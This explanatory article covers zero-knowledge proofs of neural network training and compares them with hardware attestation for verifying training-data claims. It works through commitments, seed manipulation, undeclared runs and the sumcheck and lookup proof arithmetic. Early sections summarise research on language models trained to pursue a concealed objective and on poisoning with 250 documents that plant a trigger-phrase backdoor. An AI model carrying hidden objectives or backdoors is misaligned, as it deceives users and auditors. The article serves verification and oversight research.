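# Zero-knowledge proofs of neural network training as an alternative to hardware attestation

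## Training claims, cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation

A zero-knowledge proof of training is cryptographic evidence that a neural network was produced by running a specific training procedure on a specific dataset. A second party can check the proof without seeing the network or the data. Suppose an AI developer tells a regulator that it trained a model only on dataset D, using training objective L, the formula that scored the model's outputs during training. D might be a licensed corpus, or a collection of scientific text with the dangerous virology removed. The developer treats the data, the objective and the finished model as trade secrets and won't share them, so the regulator has to decide whether to believe the claim without inspecting any of them.

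A developer's claim about how it trained a model is currently roughly as credible as the developer's reputation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) observes that such claims rest on trust and that developers can falsify reports about their own data. Disclosure laws do not solve this problem. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, but it does not expressly require a searchable list of works, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. On 18 November 2026, xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse a judge's refusal to block enforcement of the law against the company. California defends the law as serving public transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

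A regulator has good reason to care about a model's training data as well as its behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective through the few documents used to plant it. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the exercise does not isolate what the data alone contributed. Marks and colleagues also concede that the planted documents may have made the search unrealistically easy.

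The word "only" also matters in a claim that a model was trained only on certain data, because leaving out even a tiny part of the dataset can hide something that changes the model's behavior. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, mixed a few hundred malicious documents into the clean training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behaved normally otherwise; with 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads).

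### How training turns data into weights

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to get an output. Training starts from initial weights W_0, usually random, and adjusts them in many small steps.

In each step the training program takes a batch, a small group of examples from the dataset. The forward pass runs the batch through the network layer by layer, multiplying by matrices of weights and applying simple non-linear functions in between. The intermediate results are the activations. A loss function then scores the outputs, with a lower score for a better answer; for a language model it usually measures how little probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and uses the chain rule of calculus to work out, for every weight, how fast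 the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Together these slopes make up the gradient. Finally the optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into changes, updates the weights. The simplest such rule is

W_{t+1} = W_t − η · g_t

where g_t is the gradient at step t and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Most optimizers in use also keep running averages of past gradients and carry them from one step to the next. After T steps the developer stops, and W_T is the finished model.

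A model with a single weight w illustrates the training cycle. It predicts w·x for an input x, and its loss is (w·x − y)², where y is the right answer. If w starts at 1 and the training example is x = 1, y = 0, the forward pass gives 1 and the loss is 1. The gradient is 2·(w·x − y)·x = 2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the new weight is 1 − 0.1·2 = 0.8.

Repeating a real training run requires the data and the loss, to which Choi and colleagues add the order of the data, the choice of model, the optimizer, the random seeds and possibly details of the software and hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls the weights a "nearly-deterministic" result of these inputs. Computer chips round their arithmetic, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so two runs of the same recipe end in slightly different weights.

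### Why the finished weights do not settle the claim

Even if the developer handed over W_T, the regulator could not read the dataset from it. Statistical tests known as membership inference try to tell whether a given text was in the training set, typically by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest of these tests on models of up to a billion parameters. In practical settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) makes the more basic objection that a test counts as evidence only if its false positive rate is known, and nobody can soundly establish that rate for most such tests. The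 paper allows exceptions, including random marker strings that a data owner planted beforehand and cases where the model can reproduce the text itself.

These tests also check whether particular data was used in training, but the developer is mostly claiming that nothing outside D was used. To confirm that with these tests, the regulator would have to test for everything that is not in D.

Another difficulty is that different data can lead to the same weights. In the one-weight model, the example x = 2, y = 1.5 also has a gradient of 2, so it moves the weight to 0.8 as well. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that in linear regression, the substitutes that exactly match a given data point's gradient form two continuous curves, so there are infinitely many of them. It is less clear how far this threatens audits of real networks. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*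 (2024) found that a verifier can easily detect batches forged with existing methods, because their gradients do not match the originals closely enough. But the verifier needs a record of the training to run that check, and the finished weights do not contain one.

The regulator might then ask for the training record: the data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Such a record is not hard to fabricate. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer can declare that training began at the finished weights, which leaves no training to account for. Rerunning all the recorded training would expose invented checkpoints, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits combined. It would also need unencrypted access to the data and weights, which the developer in this case refuses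 to give. The spot checks that Choi and colleagues propose take less computation but require the same access.

### Commitments and Merkle roots

The developer can at least commit to the data without revealing it. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. Changing one character of the file produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files that produce the same string.

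A commitment is a short fingerprint of this kind that is both binding and hiding (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). Binding means that the developer cannot later pass off a different file as the one committed to, and hiding means that the commitment reveals nothing about the file's contents. A bare hash is binding but does not hide well, since anyone who guesses the file can check the guess by hashing it. Mixing a secret random string into the file before hashing prevents this. The developer can later "open" the commitment by handing over the file and the random string, or can keep both secret and prove statements about the file.

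A developer usually commits to a large dataset with a Merkle tree. For four documents, the developer hashes each one to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, then hashes h1 with h2 to get h12 and h3 with h4 to get h34. Hashing h12 with h34 gives the Merkle root, which commits the developer to all four documents and their order. To show that document 3 belongs to the set, the developer supplies the document and a path of two hashes, h4 and h12. The regulator recomputes h3, then h34, then the root, and compares it with the root on file. The path grows by one hash each time the dataset doubles, so a set of about a million documents needs a path of 20 hashes.

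*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) applied the idea to training. The developer puts the training data, the initial weights and the order of the examples into a hash tree and signs the root. A verifier can later check the disclosed data against the root and repeat the training to see whether it produces the same network. The root prevents the developer from changing these inputs later, but the evidence that they produced the network still comes from rerunning the training on disclosed data. On its own, a commitment to D shows that the developer had fixed some dataset by a certain date, but not that the model was trained on it.

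### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can supply the connection. NIST, the US standards institute, says the technique proves that a mathematical statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The prover makes the proof, the verifier checks it, and the secret information is called the witness.

An everyday use of zero-knowledge proofs is proving one's age online. Shelat (2026), in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation will build a more private digital world*, describes how a person with a digital ID can prove to a website that they are over 18 without sharing anything else, including their name or birth date. The statement is roughly "I hold a validly signed ID whose birth date is at least 18 years ago", and the witness is the ID.

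Four properties make this useful. The first is completeness, which means that an adult with a genuine ID who follows the protocol can always produce a proof that the website accepts. The second is soundness, which means that a 16-year-old has only a negligible chance of producing an acceptable proof. In most practical systems, soundness holds only against cheats with realistic amounts of computing power. Cryptographers call a proof of this kind an "argument", a distinction that Balan and colleagues note but set aside for convenience.

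The zero-knowledge property protects the adult by keeping the information on the ID private. Cryptographers define this property using a simulator, a procedure that, without the witness (here, the ID), produces transcripts that look just like those of a real proof. A transcript that anyone could have produced without the ID cannot leak the information on the ID.

A proof is succinct if it is short and checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation. A succinct proof does not necessarily keep the underlying data secret. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that many blockchain systems advertised as "zero-knowledge" use only the succinctness and hide nothing. The regulator in the training case needs both succinctness and secrecy, because it is not allowed to see the data and cannot practically repeat the run.

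For training, the statement is roughly "the weights in this commitment are the result of running this procedure on the dataset in that commitment". The witness contains the dataset, the weights, and the intermediate activations and gradients. For soundness, *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers a method based on decision trees, requires that anyone who can produce a valid proof know a dataset and a model that the training algorithm derives from it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) requires all four properties in proofs that a language model's developer makes for an auditor. In both schemes the verifier knows the training algorithm or objective. To keep L secret too, a developer must commit to it and move it into the witness, which makes the proof more demanding.

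A short message can establish facts about a long, hidden computation. In outline, the prover rewrites the computation as a very large system of equations, commits to all the values in it, and answers challenges that the verifier picks at random. The encoding spreads any error widely, so values that break even one equation fail almost every challenge. Proofs of training do much of this checking with a protocol called sumcheck.

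### Trusted hardware

The other way to back up the claim is to run the training on a chip that produces a signed report of what it ran. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the owner's operating system. The chip hashes the code and configuration it loads, then signs this hash, called the measurement, with a secret key to produce an attestation. A chain of certificates links the key to the chip's vendor. A regulator who knows the hash of the agreed training program checks the signature and compares the two hashes. If the program also hashes its dataset and final weights, the attestation can tie those to the run too. The training runs as ordinary code, and the data and weights stay inside the TEE.

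With either method, the regulator receives a certificate and the developer keeps its secrets. The methods differ in what the regulator has to trust and how much computation they require. According to Allen and colleagues, zero-knowledge proofs rely only on cryptographic hardness, the assumption that certain mathematical problems are infeasible to solve. The security of a TEE depends on trusting the hardware manufacturer and on no secrets leaking through side channels such as timing or power use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on AI verification that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted in May 2026, identifies slow proving as the main problem with zero-knowledge proofs, even when a model is only answering queries. Proving a training step involves more work, because the step adds a backward pass and an update to the forward pass used to answer a query. Attestation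 requires less computation, but the regulator then depends on the vendor's chips and the vendor's care with its keys, and the chip may be in the developer's own building.

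## What a proof of training states, and what it leaves open

How much a regulator learns from a proof of training depends on the exact statement the proof supports. Cryptographers write such a statement as a relation, which consists of public values, secret values and the conditions that connect them.

### The formal relation

In a proof of training the public values are C_D, a commitment to the dataset; C_W, a commitment to the final weights; and P, the training procedure. P includes the network's architecture, the loss, the optimizer, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. The witness, which only the developer sees, consists of the dataset D, the weights W, the random seed s, and the random strings r_D and r_W that the developer mixed into the two commitments. The relation holds if all three of these equations hold:

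C_D = Com(D; r_D)

C_W = Com(W; r_W)

W = P(D, s)

The seed is a number from which the training program derives its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. *ZKBoost* uses the same relation for decision trees, apart from the seed.

In the earlier one-weight model, P is "start at w = 1 and take one step with a learning rate of 0.1", D is the single example x = 1, y = 0, and W is 0.8. The example x = 2, y = 1.5 also satisfies the third equation, but it fails the first because C_D commits the developer to x = 1, y = 0.

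The third equation requires exact equality, which ordinary GPU training does not reliably achieve because rounding can differ from run to run. *ZKBoost* therefore replaces floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, which are integers that stand for fractions with a set number of digits. The resulting models match the accuracy of ordinary ones to within 1%. But the developer has to deploy the fixed-point model, because the proof does not cover a near-identical one trained in the usual way.

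The starting weights must either be public or follow from P and s. Otherwise, the developer could put the weights of a model already trained on forbidden data into the witness, take one harmless step on D, and prove that step.

Finally, the prover has to show that it knows a witness, not merely that one exists. Hashes are so short that almost any C_D will have some dataset that fits it, so a proof that one exists would establish very little. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the hash function SHA-256. Some pairs of 257-bit inputs must produce the same output because there are more inputs than outputs, but one can prove this without knowing any such pair.

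### The first proof of training

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) formulated this notion and built a proof for logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into the probability of a "yes". The closest earlier work they knew of, a proof system called Ligero++, could show only that a linear model fitted its data well, not how it was trained. Ligero++ ran out of memory at 2,000 data points.

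Succinct proofs work well for addition and multiplication but poorly for rounding and comparisons, and fixed-point arithmetic needs a rounding step after each multiplication. For rounding and comparisons, Garg and colleagues used MPC-in-the-head. MPC, or multiparty computation, lets several parties compute a result together from data that none of them sees whole. In MPC-in-the-head, the prover simulates all the parties, 512 of them in the test, and commits to a record of what each one saw. The verifier then picks some parties at random and checks that their records agree. A false computation leaves records that conflict, while the records of a limited number of parties reveal nothing about the data. Succinct proofs cover the remaining arithmetic and keep the whole proof small.

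The largest test used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, or 4 GB of data. Ordinary training took about 1 second. On a single processor thread, proving the training took 518 seconds and proving that the prover had encoded the data consistently took another 3,690, so the two proving steps together took about 4,200 times as long as ordinary training. Verification took less than half a minute. The proof was under 350 MB, including an estimated 140 MB at most for a preparatory phase that Garg and colleagues did not implement or time. Some of the overhead comes from the arithmetic, because training in the large finite field that the proof requires took 11.5 seconds even without a proof.

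These costs appear to be for a single pass through the data. With batches of 1,024 records, one pass takes 256 steps, and 256 step proofs of 765 KB each add up to the 196 MB size of the training part of the proof. The proof is about a slightly simplified version of P, which uses three straight line segments instead of the usual S-shaped curve to turn the sum into a probability.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extended zero-knowledge proofs of training to deep networks, without requiring the prover to fix the number of training steps in advance. Only one of the earlier systems that *zkLLMPoT* used as baselines in October 2026, the 2023 logistic regression proof, had public code.

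### Keeping the loss secret

In all the schemes so far, P is public, so the regulator sees the loss. To hide it, the developer moves the whole of P into the witness and publishes a commitment C_P to it. The third equation becomes

W = U(P, D, s)

where U is a public, general-purpose program that reads a description of a training procedure and carries it out. The regulator inspects U once and never sees P. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a private training specification of this kind for frontier models, though they have not yet built the system.

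If P is hidden, the regulator learns only that W came from D by some procedure the developer has fixed, which could be almost anything. If U can run any program, P might be "ignore the data and output the following weights". Limiting U to gradient descent on standard kinds of layers rules this out, but the loss could still count one document a million times, or reward the model for recommending the developer's own products. To learn anything useful about a hidden loss, the regulator also needs a proof that the P inside C_P has some property the regulator cares about.

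This works for properties that a program can check. The developer could prove that the loss consists only of next-token prediction, or that any extra terms come from a public list and carry a small weight. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that developers publish limits on the total computation and the number of steps, or a commitment that the run includes no reinforcement learning, and prove that the hidden specification respects them. The developer could not prove in this way that the loss does not teach the model to deceive users, because nobody knows how to write a program that decides that.

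The problem is even harder when the loss depends on another neural network, as in training on human preferences, where a separate reward model scores the main model's answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest giving the reward model its own commitment and training proof. The regulator would then know where the reward model came from, but would still have to find out what was in the preference data it was trained on.

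A developer could also publish the form of the loss and hide only its coefficients. This reveals part of the secret, but the proof no longer needs a general-purpose U, and the developer can prove that each coefficient lies between two public limits.

### What the committed data contain

The developer's original claim can be false even if the procedure is public and the proof is perfectly sound. Most of the gaps described below would remain if trusted hardware had attested the run instead.

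One gap is that C_D fixes the dataset without describing it. If the developer leaves the dangerous virology papers in D and calls the set "filtered", its proof is just as valid as an honest developer's. Finding out what D contains takes a further proof about the same commitment. In ZkAudit, a system described by Allen and colleagues, the developer first proves the training, and an auditor can later request the result of any function of the committed data and weights, but the auditor has to know which function to request.

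For a claim about where the data came from, the natural function compares each record with an outside list. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, applies this to a case where a bank suspects a fintech company of training on the bank's customer records. Before the training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records. The company commits to its training set and later proves that it trained a linear or logistic regression model on that set. It also proves, for each training record, whether the record is in the bank's set. The auditor sees no raw records from either side. On a public dataset of credit card customers, the check identified every record that came from the bank and flagged no others.

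The list check adds 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds per record, regardless of the dataset's size, so checking a million records would add 20 GB and 75 minutes. The more serious weakness is that the protocol doesn't ensure that the training proof and the list check use the same data table. The training proof uses commitments to columns, the list check uses commitments to rows, and Sharma assumes that both come from the same table. If they don't, a company could train on stolen records and submit legitimate ones for the check. Sharma ranks fixing this as the first priority for future work.

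Exact matching also works better for showing that every record in D is on a list of licensed works than for showing that no record is on a list of forbidden works. An altered record fails the first check, so the developer has a reason to keep its data clean. But changing one character in a forbidden document is enough to get it past the second.

The list itself has to come from someone the regulator trusts. Garg and colleagues suggest that whoever supplies the data could sign it, and the developer could then prove that it holds valid signatures on its committed inputs. They expect this to take far less computation than the training proof. But signatures do not survive editing well. Under C2PA, an industry standard that Balan and colleagues discuss, cameras sign their photographs, but cropping or resizing a photograph breaks the link to the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the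 new version, but then everyone has to trust the software. Training data is also heavily processed before it reaches the network, and Balan and colleagues found that current pipelines do not make this stage fully verifiable, so a signature on a raw document does not by itself guarantee anything about the tokens in D.

No list exists for a category as loose as "dangerous virology", so the developer could instead run a public classifier on the committed data and prove what share it flagged. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose doing this on a random sample of the dataset, which works for estimating a share but is likely to miss a handful of documents. If the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues planted in their largest model's training data were of average length, a random sample of 100,000 documents would have about a 15% chance of including at least one, which the classifier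 would then have to recognise.

### Who picks the seed

A developer can produce a valid proof of training with any random seed, so it can try many seeds and prove only the run it prefers. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, call this rejection sampling. A lender that wants to turn down a particular applicant could train a thousand credit models on the same data with different seeds, pick one that happens to reject that person, and produce a valid proof of training for it.

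Tan and colleagues tested how many predictions a cheat could reverse by choosing the seed. On each of five datasets, they trained a reference logistic regression model and then 1,000 more that differed only in the seed. Among predictions about which the reference model was reasonably confident (a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55), changing the seed could reverse 13.5% on the most affected dataset and 1.5% on the least affected. Among the less confident predictions, it could reverse between 43% and 49%. A cheat could target any one of these predictions, but could not necessarily reverse them all with a single seed.

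The simplest remedy is for the regulator to choose the seed after the developer has committed to the data, which the protocol of Garg and colleagues allows. This remedy works less well with many verifiers, because retraining the model with a fresh seed for each of them would be too expensive for the developer. The regulator also has to limit restarts, or the developer can report a hardware fault whenever it dislikes a result and get another seed.

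A public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers, could supply one seed for all verifiers, but everyone would then depend on the beacon. Deriving the seed by hashing the developer's commitment C_D does not help, as Tan and colleagues point out, because the developer can change the random string r_D to get a new commitment to the same data, and therefore a new seed. Hashing the data itself prevents this, but the developer must then prove that it hashed the whole dataset correctly, which adds significant overhead. The developer could still get a new seed by moving a comma in one document, unless an outside list specifies the exact text.

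It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. The experiment covered only logistic regression, and nobody is going to repeat a frontier training run a thousand times to find a convenient seed. The risk is probably greatest in a short round of fine-tuning at the end, which takes little enough compute to repeat. The developer could also exploit any other choice made after seeing results, including the learning rate and when to stop, so P needs to be fixed before the run as well. Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by proving that the finished model is close to the mathematical optimum for its data, but this works only for certain kinds of model.

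### Changes after the proof

A proof of training applies to the weights in C_W, but the developer can keep training after making the proof. For example, it might prove a clean run on D and then fine-tune the model on a few hundred documents outside D. The proof would still hold for the weights in C_W, but it would not cover the fine-tuned model.

To cover later changes, the developer has to prove each new round of training, starting from the weights in the previous commitment. This is easier when the new round is light fine-tuning, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes as the natural place to start with training proofs, because only a small added part of the model changes while the large base stays fixed. But the proofs cover only the rounds that the developer declares, and a missing round can be detected only if someone checks the model that people are actually using.

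That check is difficult for a model behind an online service. Balan and colleagues note that customers who send a question and get an answer cannot verify which model produced it. The provider may be running a cheaper model than customers paid for, or one with a different training history from the model in the proof.

A proof of inference shows that a particular answer came from the model in a particular commitment. If that commitment is the same C_W, the customer has a complete chain of proofs from the dataset to the answer. When Balan and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, they knew of no system that had linked all the stages this way.

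Slow proving is the other obstacle. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system for proving inference, takes up to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, and a chatbot normally needs a forward pass for every token it writes. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, newer systems can prove a whole generated sequence at once instead of proving the growing text again for each token.

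Spot checks would reduce the amount of proving required. The provider could commit to a log of all its answers and prove only those that the regulator then picks at random. If the provider used a different model for 1% of answers, 100 checks would miss it 37% of the time and 500 checks less than 1% of the time. Spot checks work only if the log is complete. They also cover only the network itself, and a provider can change a model's behaviour considerably by adding hidden instructions to the customer's question, without changing W.

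### Runs that nobody declared

A developer can prove how it trained one model without disclosing that it trained another. It might prove to the regulator that model A was trained without the forbidden data, while training model B on that data for internal use or for sale under a different name. The seed problem is partly a case of this, since the 999 models that the lender threw away were also undeclared runs.

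Undeclared runs can also contaminate declared ones. The developer could train B on pirated books, have B write summaries of them, and put the summaries in D. Every document in D would then be the developer's own property, and the proof for A would still be valid.

Cryptography alone cannot show that a run did not happen, so the proposed remedies involve watching the hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes tapping a data centre's network cables to capture evidence of what the chips are doing. Inspectors would then check a random sample of records that the operator had already committed to, at first on isolated computers and possibly later with zero-knowledge proofs, if the technology matures. The same evidence could show whether the chips are training a model or answering queries, and whether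 only approved models are in use.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also rely on network taps, because their scheme checks only some of the steps in a run, and a developer that supplied every record could invent a consistent set for "phantom computations" that never took place. In the stronger version of their design, the auditor owns the tap, so the regulator would at least not have to trust a device that the developer controls. The taps capture traffic between servers but not between the chips inside one server. They also capture nothing at data centres where they haven't been installed, so the regulator still needs another way to locate the developer's chips.

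## How one training step is proved

Proof systems check exact equations between whole numbers, but GPUs train with rounded fractions, so the developer first rewrites the training step in whole numbers. The developer then proves the matrix products and the non-linear functions with different techniques, using commitments to ensure that the separate proofs use the same values.

### Fixed-point numbers in a finite field

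The whole numbers belong to a finite field, which consists of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Addition and multiplication wrap around at p, so with p = 101, 60 + 50 = 9. To encode a fraction, the developer multiplies it by a fixed scale, usually a power of two, and rounds the result, as *Bionetta* (2025) describes. Negative numbers wrap around too, so −40 becomes p − 40. Proof software such as *NanoZK* (2026) therefore treats values above a cut-off as negative.

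Suppose a one-weight model has w = 0.5, the training example is x = 2, y = 3, and the learning rate is 0.1. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is (w·x − y)·x. At a scale of 10, the developer encodes w as 5, x as 20, y as 30 and the learning rate as 1.

| Quantity | Ordinary arithmetic | Integers at scale 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.5 · 2 = 1 | 5 · 20 = 100 = 10·10 + 0 | 10 |
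| Error | 1 − 3 = −2 | 10 − 30 = −20 | −20 |
| Gradient | −2 · 2 = −4 | −20 · 20 = −400 = 10·(−40) + 0 | −40 |
| Gradient times learning rate | 0.1 · (−4) = −0.4 | 1 · (−40) = −40 = 10·(−4) + 0 | −4 |
| New weight | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 5 − (−4) = 9 | 9 |

Multiplying two encoded numbers also multiplies their scales. The product 5 · 20 = 100 stands for 1 at a scale of 100, so the prover has to bring it back to a scale of 10. It does this by supplying a quotient q and a remainder r that satisfy

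product = 10q + r, with r between 0 and 9.

The quotient also needs limits, because this equation has extra solutions in a finite field. With p = 10,007, a product of 100 should give q = 10 and r = 0. But q = 3,012 and r = 1 also works, since 30,121 wraps around to 100. A cheating prover could use this second solution to turn a prediction of 1 into 301.2. *ZKBoost* therefore requires the equation to hold for ordinary integers, without wrapping around. In this example, the proof can ensure this by also checking that q lies between −500 and 499.

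Rounding down also distorts training. A gradient of 0.4 should lower the weight by 0.04. At a scale of 10, the update is 4 = 10·0 + 4, which rounds to nothing. A gradient of −0.4 gives −4 = 10·(−1) + 6, and the weight rises by 0.1 instead of 0.04. Rounding to the nearest integer removes the bias. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, the paper that introduced ZkAudit, do this for a product a and a divisor c with the constraint

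2a + c = 2c·b + r, with r between 0 and 2c − 1,

where b is the rounded result. For a = 17 and c = 10 this reads 44 = 20·2 + 4, so b = 2. Proper rounding improved the accuracy of their trained models by up to 11%.

But rounding to the nearest integer would still discard both of the small updates above. Keeping them requires a finer scale, which matters more for training than for inference because the learning rate makes updates so small. In tests by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, proving one training step of an image classifier on a single image took 47.5 seconds at a scale of 2^12 and 328.3 seconds at 2^15. Each extra bit nearly doubled the time because it doubled the size of the tables their method uses to check ranges.

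With a finer scale, products also overflow the field after fewer multiplications. At a scale of 2^16, a product of 16 numbers close to 1 does not fit in a field of about 2^254 elements, a size that many proof systems use. Rescaling after every layer prevents this. Some newer systems use fields of about 2^31 elements because arithmetic in them is faster. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) points out that multiplying two integers wider than 16 bits can overflow such a field. The prover then has to split each number across several field elements.

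### Matrix products by sumcheck

A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs multiplies the activations by a matrix of about a million weights. The verifier can check the result without redoing the multiplication, by turning each matrix into a polynomial and testing the polynomials at a random point.

The polynomial is the matrix's multilinear extension. It equals the matrix's entries when its variables are 0 or 1, and no variable in it has a power above one. For a 2 × 2 matrix A with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, it is

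Ã(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)·A[0,0] + (1 − x)y·A[0,1] + x(1 − y)·A[1,0] + xy·A[1,1].

The extension of a larger matrix has one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers, so the extension of a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has 20 variables.

Let A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]], with arithmetic modulo 101. The prover says that their product is C = [[19,22],[43,50]]. The extensions are

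Ã(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

B̃(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y

C̃(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.

If C really is the product of A and B, then for every x and y

C̃(x, y) = Ã(x, 0)·B̃(0, y) + Ã(x, 1)·B̃(1, y).

When x and y are 0 or 1, this is the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices. Both sides are multilinear, so if they agree at those four points they agree everywhere.

The verifier picks the random point (2, 3). The left side is C̃(2, 3) = 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100, and the right side is 5·8 + 6·10 = 100.

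For large matrices the sum has too many terms for the verifier to add up, and the verifier isn't allowed to see A and B anyway. The sumcheck protocol deals with the length of the sum. The prover replaces the 0 or 1 in the sum with a variable X and sends the resulting round polynomial,

g(X) = Ã(2, X)·B̃(X, 3) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then picks a random challenge, 4, and computes g(4) = 144, which is 43 modulo 101. Now it only has to confirm that Ã(2, 4)·B̃(4, 3) = 43. The two factors are 9 and 16, and 9 · 16 = 144, which is 43 modulo 101.

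The prover has to show that 9 and 16 come from the committed matrices. An ordinary hash doesn't allow this, so these systems use a polynomial commitment, which lets the prover show the value of a committed polynomial at a chosen point without revealing the rest of it.

Suppose the prover had claimed that the bottom-right entry of C was 51 instead of 50. The left-hand side would be 106, or 5 modulo 101, and the prover would have to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The true g does not, so the prover would have to send a different one. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the verifier's challenge has at most a 2 in 101 chance of hitting one of them. The false C also has at most a 2 in 101 chance of matching the true one at the verifier's first random point.

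A longer sum takes more rounds, and each round replaces one more binary digit with a random number. With m rounds, and polynomials of degree at most d in each variable, the sumcheck part of the soundness error is at most

m·d / |F|,

where |F| is the number of elements in the field. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the sum takes ten rounds with polynomials of degree two, which contributes 20/|F|. Choosing the first random point adds another 20/|F|, one for each of its coordinates. In a field of about 2^254 elements, the total is below 2^−248.

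Sumcheck requires little arithmetic from the prover compared with the matrix multiplication being proved. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, A and B, takes about a billion multiplications. Once the verifier has chosen the first point, the prover can condense A to a single row and B to a single column with a few million multiplications. The prover still has to compute the product, though, and each multiplication in a large field is much slower than an ordinary GPU multiplication.

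Basic sumcheck also leaks some information. The value 9 in the example is a combination of A's entries, and enough such combinations would reveal the matrix. Zero-knowledge versions hide these values inside further commitments. The developer can also make the proof without a live verifier by using the Fiat–Shamir method, which derives each challenge from a hash of everything the developer has committed to and sent so far. This works because the developer can't predict the hash before fixing its answers.

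### Non-linear functions

For comparisons and functions such as exponentials, most provers use a lookup argument, which shows that every value in a secret list appears in a public table. A lookup argument can also check remainders with a table of the numbers from 0 to 9.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, use this technique to prove low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the base model and trains small added matrices. Write s_i for the secret values, t_j for the table entries and m_j for the number of times t_j occurs in the secret list. If every secret value is in the table, then

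Σ 1/(X + s_i) = Σ m_j/(X + t_j)

for every X at which the fractions are defined. For the remainders 3, 3 and 7, both sides equal 2/(X + 3) + 1/(X + 7). If the prover slips in a remainder of 12, the left side gains a term 1/(X + 12) that no choice of counts can produce on the right. The prover commits to the list and the counts, the verifier picks a random X, and sumcheck confirms that the two sums are equal.

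To prove that it computed a function φ correctly, the prover uses a table of input-output pairs. The verifier picks a random number α, which is used to merge each pair into a single value, x + α·φ(x). The prover commits to its inputs and outputs before learning α, so it can't adjust a wrong output to match a table entry.

Tables can't be arbitrarily long, and those in zkLoRA have 65,536 entries, while the numbers in the network can be much larger. The prover therefore splits each input z into a multiple of a fixed number plus a remainder, looks up the function at the multiple instead of at z, and uses further lookups to show that it split z correctly.

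Softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities, takes more work to prove. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Liao and colleagues avoid the division by subtracting a constant from every score, chosen so that the exponentials add up to 1. The exponents span far too wide a range for one table, so the prover writes each as five digits, looks up the exponential of the value each digit represents, and multiplies the results, since e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b. The proof also has to check that the probabilities add up to 1, apart from rounding, or the prover could change them by subtracting a different constant.

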